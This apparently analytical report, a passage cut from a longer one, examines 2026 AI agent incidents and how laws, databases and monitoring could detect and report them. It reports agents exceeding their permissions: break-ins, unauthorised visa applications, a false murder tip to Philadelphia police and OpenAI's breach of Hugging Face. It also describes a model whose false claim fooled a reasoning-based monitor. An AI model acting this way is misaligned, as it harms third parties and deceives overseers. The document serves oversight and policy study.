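| Earliest of the three break-ins in Anthropic's first search | April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | About 3 to 4 months |
| First visa application | May | By early October | Early October | 9 October | At most about 5 months |
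| Other 19 visa applications | August | By early October | Early October | 9 October | At most about 2 months |
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 16 to 21 July | Hugging Face had already noticed | 21 July | 7 to 12 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October | 9 October | 72 days |

By the police's dates, Anthropic called 81 days after the tip, mostly because nobody at the company knew about it for the first 72. The other nine days were still slow by the company's own standard, since in July it had notified organisations three days after finding the break-ins. Anthropic says it informed the police as soon as it finished its technical review. But a short message on 28 September, with the date and the name of the website, would have been enough for the police to find the tip.

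The search of 481 million transcripts had not already brought the tip to light because it was for cases at least as serious as the four break-ins, and the tip was much less serious. What Anthropic was looking for probably mattered too. Over the summer it was looking for agents that had reached the internet when they should not have, whereas Haiku was supposed to be on the web and misused a page that it had permission to visit. The real-time classifier that Anthropic described on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* has a similar focus. It blocks attempts to escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access, and alerts a person, but submitting a form on a permitted website is neither of these.

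After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the testing process that had produced it and added a validation step for future tests. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It moved some public tests offline, stopped others, and began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems. The suspension should prevent similar cases while it lasts, but customers' agents will still be on the web, and tests without live access reveal less about how those agents will behave there.

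### Minimal impact or unacceptable delay

Anthropic considers the cases in its October report much less severe than the break-ins. It says they had "minimal real-world impact" and, to its knowledge, involved no customer data. It thinks most of them show persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. It thinks Claude wrote the police tip as an example to complete an exercise and did not intend to mislead anyone. The company published the report as part of an effort to be more open about how its models behave.

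Philadelphia's police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It said its own safeguards had limited the impact, but that it was no less serious that an AI system had posed as a person with knowledge of a murder. Cross reports that the White House demanded that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, found it encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed the incidents voluntarily, but thought they showed the need for credible checks by independent outsiders.

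As far as anyone knows, Anthropic is right that the tip did no harm, because a spam filter that the company did not control stopped it. Anthropic could not have limited any damage, because it did not know about the tip. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent two months pursuing an invented witness before Anthropic warned them.

Anthropic also deserves some credit for disclosing the cases voluntarily, given the criticism that followed. Google's case, which shows the alternative to voluntary disclosure, is the best argument for Stosz's proposal, since the public cannot tell a company with no incidents from one that has not disclosed them.

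### Ways to find out sooner

Automated monitoring is the only available method that can stop an action before it does damage. In Anthropic's tests, its new real-time monitors reliably caught the three break-ins from its first search. But a monitor that reads models' written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it treated the model's mistaken claim that nothing was real as true. Monitors probably need to assess an agent's actions separately from its explanation of them. Anthropic's latest tools also blocked every case in the October report when the company tested them, but testing on known cases does not show how well the tools would detect a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

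Retrospective searches are slower, but companies can use them to look for problems that nobody had thought of when the logs were made. They only work if companies keep the logs and someone decides to search them. Anthropic found three break-ins within a day of starting its search, so almost all of the detection delay in those cases came before anyone had looked. A company could search new logs every week, and search old ones again whenever it learns of a new type of incident. People could also read a small random sample of logs without looking for anything in particular, which would help find problems that are not yet on any list.

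Reports from affected third parties worked well for Hugging Face, a technology company with good security staff and its own AI tools, but badly almost everywhere else. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed a break-in, and the police had no reason to look at a message in a spam folder. Even an alert victim may not know whom to contact. If developers labelled their test agents' web traffic with the company's name and a contact address, and the agents could not remove the label, a website owner who saw something odd could report it the same day.

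Researchers outside the companies can also count incidents in transcripts that users make public. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did this in *Scheming in the wild*, for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They searched transcripts shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026 for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems. They argue that laboratory tests may produce behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use, and that real-world evidence could let researchers detect a loss of control as it happens.

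This method has the advantage of needing no cooperation from AI companies. But like the Reddit studies, it misses whatever users do not notice or post. It would not have detected the police tip, the visa applications or the break-ins, because these happened in companies' own tests, where no customers could take screenshots.

### More incidents, more use or more searching

Most of these cases became public between July and October 2026, which makes it look as if agents suddenly started misbehaving that summer. Much of that impression comes from the searches, since the actions themselves go back to at least January. The number of incidents that developers find can be written as

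incidents found = runs × incidents per run × share detected.

Suppose a company performs 10 million runs in one year, with one serious incident per million, and detects 20% of the incidents. It finds two. The next year it performs 40 million runs and detects 80% of the incidents, so it finds 32, although its agents are as reliable as before. Someone who saw only the two totals would conclude that the problem had become 16 times worse. The number of people and organisations harmed would have quadrupled, because the company performed four times as many runs.

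Use has grown. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests began in February 2025 with 40 exercises, and the company has added more since. The share of unintended actions that were detected also rose sharply after 21 July. Visa applications rose from one in May to 19 in August, but a single batch of tests whose practice websites failed to load could have produced all 19. Without the number of attempts in each month, the increase is weak evidence about the model's behavior.

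Public lists of incidents are also skewed by which companies publish. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 of the cases come from Anthropic's recent system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's higher count probably reflects more reporting rather than worse behavior by its agents. METR warns that it "cannot rule out the existence of much more severe incidents" that companies did not report or catch.

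Even when the number of runs is known, rates can be compared only if the runs are similar. The UK institute found 9 cases in 43 runs, a rate of 21%. That is about 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first search, which found 6 harmful runs among 141,006. But the institute had deliberately given one model internet access, whereas most of Anthropic's runs probably never reached the internet.

Anthropic made a fairer comparison by putting different models through the same simulated exercise, which had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Neither more use nor more searching can explain that difference, so it is the best evidence here on whether agents are becoming more or less reliable, and it suggests they are improving. Anthropic is cautious because the newer models took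 harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. And if companies run many more agents, the number of victims could grow even though the rate of harm has fallen by more than half.

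## What incident databases and reporting laws capture

The public learned about most of the agent incidents because a company decided to publish them or a journalist asked. Incident databases and reporting laws could make disclosure depend less on choice and luck. Databases collect cases from many sources, and laws require companies to report certain events.

### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which AI harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit a news story or other document as a report, and editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. On 21 September 2026, the newest incident was number 1697 and the newest report was number 7977. If few numbers are missing, the database held about 1,700 incidents, averaging almost five reports each.

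The five incidents at the top of its home page that day had little in common. Two involved police officers who had used a licence-plate reader system to track women. In another, a man in Florida had allegedly made sexual images of a former neighbour. A man who stabbed three children in Zürich had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and an AI scribe had added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. Only the scribe's output was wrong, while the other systems did roughly what their users wanted. A total that includes all five therefore measures neither how often AI fails nor how often people misuse it.

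Late entries also make yearly totals misleading. One of the police officers was arrested in 2022, and the Zürich attack took place in October 2024, but both cases entered the database in September 2026. Totals for past years therefore keep growing, and the latest year's total will be too low until its late entries arrive.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software instead of volunteers to gather news articles, group those about the same event, and separate incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause it. This takes less human effort, but the monitor misses events that no journalist writes about.

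A third project, MIT's tracker, rates the cases in the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that a language model reads the reports on each incident and rates 13 kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and psychological harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But "negligible" includes cases with no reported harm of that kind, so if a news story doesn't mention a victim's distress, the psychological harm will probably be rated negligible. The tracker also has the same gaps as the database, so seeing a trend in both is not independent confirmation.

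### Why a count is not a rate

None of these projects has data on how often people used the systems concerned. Suppose a famous chatbot has a billion conversations a year and 40 entries in a database, while an obscure one has 10 million conversations and 10 entries. Despite having fewer entries, the obscure chatbot has 25 times as many per conversation. If journalists report one in 10 of the famous chatbot's incidents and one in 50 of the obscure one's, the obscure chatbot's true incident rate is 125 times as high.

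Press attention varies at least this much in practice. The Australian scribe case became public because the patient told her story to the national broadcaster. Doctors at the US hospital system left 390 safety comments about their scribe, and few of the errors they described would interest a newspaper. The incident count may also rise only because more journalists are covering AI. MIT advises readers to treat patterns in its data as indicative and to check them by other means.

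Incident databases would miss some harms even with perfect press coverage. MIT says its scale rates individual incidents and so misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. If 10,000 translators each lose a fifth of their work to AI over three years, the total loss is equivalent to 2,000 full-time jobs. But nobody would have an event to submit, and a single lost order would be rated negligible. A regular survey of translators' hours would be far more likely to detect the change.

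Wei and Heim (2026) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that database entries also often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat, partly because companies and governments have little involvement. They contrast this with a US directory of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, engineers and private collections. Of the nine safety-critical industries they studied, eight have other reporting systems besides independent databases.

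### Who must report, and how fast

According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had made incident reporting mandatory specifically for general-purpose AI by November 2025. New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the European and American rules.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
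|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | DIGIT, a new state agency | 72 hours |

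These laws identify frontier models, the most advanced ones, mainly by the computing power used to train them. Illinois' SB 315 has the same 72-hour limit and essentially the same definition of an incident as New York's law.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, makes "undue delay" more specific. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

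California's definition is narrow. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (its internal parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
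- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

All these deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident. If the false tip to Philadelphia's police had been reportable, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day limit. A 72-hour limit would have led to a report six or seven days sooner, but no reporting deadline would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip.

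The first real test was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The breach caused no known injuries and nowhere near $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. It killed or injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, but the European Commission's non-binding guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The investigation could discourage other companies from reporting incidents when they are not clearly required to. But if the AI Office had accepted an inadequate notice, later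 ones would probably have been no better.

Where no rule applies, companies decide when and how to report an incident. After discovering that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

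### What the US government asked for in October 2026

No federal law clearly requires developers to report such breaches. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false tip on 9 October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

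*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first formal meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. They asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting system for developers, but discussed no new laws or rules. A company that reports late therefore risks angering the White House more than it risks a specific penalty.

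The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits, whether or not the incident affects an outsider. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the agencies do not count the trick as the primary cause of a control incident.

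Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in ordinary cybersecurity a computer system is the target. The definition of a control incident requires no injury or damage, which makes it much broader than California's definition.

Several of the practices address faults that contributed to the incidents of 2026. Developers should:

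- restrict agents' access to the internet, where possible to a list of approved sites;
- keep agents from communicating through unintended channels, as OpenAI's agents did on their message boards;
- give outsiders a way to report incidents;
- preserve evidence and test whether their monitors work;
- notify affected parties and the government, and share information publicly.

But the agencies leave severity scores for future work, so a developer still has to decide which actions are "significant". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists information sharing and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work.

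In November the task force discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks, just as the law behind cybersecurity information-sharing was about to expire (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). It later urged agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to a newsletter relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The flexibility was meant for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, so it would have helped Hugging Face more than OpenAI.

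### Whether the earlier cases were reportable

The table below applies these definitions to earlier cases as if all current and forthcoming rules had been in force at the time. Apart from California's finding on Hugging Face, the answers are interpretations, not official rulings.

| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | Voluntary federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | No | Only if it led to death or serious harm to someone's health | No |
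| Growing emotional reliance on ChatGPT | No | Possibly for individual cases of serious harm, but not for the trend | No |
| Skill loss among doctors | No | Very unlikely | No |
| Breach of Hugging Face | No, according to California officials | Unclear; OpenAI gave notice | Yes |
| False police tip and visa applications | No | Very unlikely | Probably |

No law clearly required a report in any of these cases. This is partly deliberate, because the state laws are about catastrophes. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by AI agents has yet clearly met the states' definition. A lower threshold would cover the agent incidents, which are distinct events with a date and a log.

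A duty to report incidents would do much less for the other cases. Users were already complaining about GPT-4o in public, so the authorities would have learned little from a report to a state office that they could not read online. Emotional reliance and skill loss involve no event that would trigger a reporting deadline, so a duty to publish regular measurements would work better for them. OpenAI could repeat its estimates of users in distress every quarter, using the same definitions, and health systems could publish doctors' detection rates without AI.

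### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI argues that existing rules do not reliably bring incidents to light or ensure that other developers learn from them. It notes that the reporting laws already in force did not bring the recent cases to the public's attention. Its brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
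3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable attribution of agents;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report from some of the legal consequences;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

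These would fill real gaps. All the agent incidents in the table occurred during companies' own tests, and the police tip was close to a near miss because of a spam filter. Anthropic could find its January break-in seven months later only because it still had the transcripts. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had committed the crime it reported, and with better attribution it would have known.

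The proposal for independent investigations is probably the most valuable. An outside investigator might have been quicker than Anthropic to doubt its models' own explanations of the break-ins. But investigators need access to transcripts, staff and sometimes the model itself, and GovAI notes that the limited scope of voluntary investigations so far has left important questions open.

GovAI's proposals cover frontier developers and distinct failures, so they would still miss slow harms. They also would not require developers to search their logs. A company that never searches its logs has nothing to report, and a stricter reporting duty gives it another reason not to search. The duty to preserve data would help only if developers also had to examine some of that data.

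### How aviation protects people who report

Near misses are hard to collect because often only the person who made the mistake knows what happened. Suppose a pilot misreads a sign, starts to cross a runway that is in use, and stops in time. If the pilot could lose their licence for reporting this, they have a strong reason to say nothing. If reporting is safe, and 20 other pilots describe the same confusing sign, the airport can replace it before two planes collide.

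The United States has a system for such reports, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no regulatory power over airlines, runs it on behalf of their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes reporters' names, and the FAA generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

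Wei and Heim call NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System the gold standard for voluntary reporting systems run by a non-regulator. They argue that learning from mistakes and holding people accountable often require opposite designs, because the threat of a fine discourages the candid reports needed for learning. Achieving both may therefore take separate systems. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, also has no power to regulate, so companies are more willing to cooperate.

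A proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, combines the two aims similarly. It would require AI companies to report certain incidents, add voluntary reporting for the rest, give the public an accessible way to report, and create an independent agency to investigate significant cases.

Aviation's reporting model will not transfer perfectly to AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report hides the reporter well. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual test may identify the developer even without its name. AI reporters would therefore have to rely more on legal protection than pilots do. That protection could cover individual engineers as well as companies, since an engineer who misconfigured a test may be the first to notice the mistake.

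### Objections to wider reporting

Overload is the most obvious danger. Suppose ten developers each perform 10 million agent runs a year, and one run in 10,000 is a near miss. They would send 10,000 reports a year. At four hours a report, handling them would take about 24 full-time staff, which a national government can afford. But if a loose definition made one run in 100 reportable, there would be a million reports, and the serious ones would be easy to overlook.

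Developers could instead report serious cases individually and send monthly totals for minor ones, along with the number of runs and the share they checked. Officials could then calculate rates, which no public database can provide.

Legal exposure is a better reason for companies to resist. As Hoefer points out, a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Such liability would encourage developers to prevent harm, but could also make them less willing to report it.

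IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier think-tank proposal, would protect companies from liability for taking part in the reporting scheme and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. The protection needs limits, or a company could escape responsibility for anything by reporting it. A reasonable compromise would be to bar the report as evidence in court but let victims sue using other evidence, such as their own server logs.

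Confidentiality encourages candour, but it can leave the public and other developers uninformed. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Full publication is also risky, because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a server helps criminals too. Wei and Heim distinguish between security vulnerabilities, which are risky to share, and safety hazards, which people must share to learn from them. Many agent incidents involve both. Regulators could publish a summary quickly and release the technical details once the affected organisations have fixed the flaw.

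The most serious objection to these rules is that they cover only a few large developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents, whose risks depend on their autonomy, tools and where people use them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see such use, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

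A criminal who releases a worm will not report it, whatever the law requires, so reports would have to come from victims, internet providers and security companies. Wei and Heim describe a similar arrangement for pesticides in the United States, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several agencies contribute information because the harm is so widely spread. Clinicians could report harms from chatbots if they routinely asked patients in a crisis about their chatbot use and had somewhere to report the answers.

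Matias and Zhang also warn that the RAISE Act encourages some companies to avoid reporting, and that there are no common standards for describing incidents. They recommend reducing the burden of filing reports and making conflicts of interest easier to see. Without shared definitions, the reports that New York, California and the EU collect may be as hard to compare as the entries in today's databases.

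### What companies promise to look for

Companies only have to report harms they have discovered, so what gets reported depends heavily on whether they look for harms that nobody has listed. Their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they manage severe risks, are a natural place to promise this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of these frameworks in December 2025 for SaferAI, a non-profit, using 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

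Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and do not define a process for detecting new threats. Many also describe actions the company "may consider", so outsiders cannot tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

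Companies with low scores may still look for unknown risks, because Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments rather than practice. For unknown risks, they focused mainly on open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail without a fixed list of failures. Anthropic built Clio to discover unexpected uses of Claude after release, and OpenAI has searched real conversations for signs of distress. But a company that hasn't promised to do such work can stop at any time. The benchmark is also demanding for a young industry, although the researchers calculate that a company would score 54% if it matched the best commitment its peers have already made on each criterion.

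California can now fine companies up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give theirs to the AI Office. But if a framework doesn't cover unknown risks, enforcing it will not make anyone search for them, and the threat of a fine may lead companies to promise less. Legislators could avoid this by setting a minimum, such as requiring companies to regularly review randomly chosen logs after release and publish how many they read and what they found.
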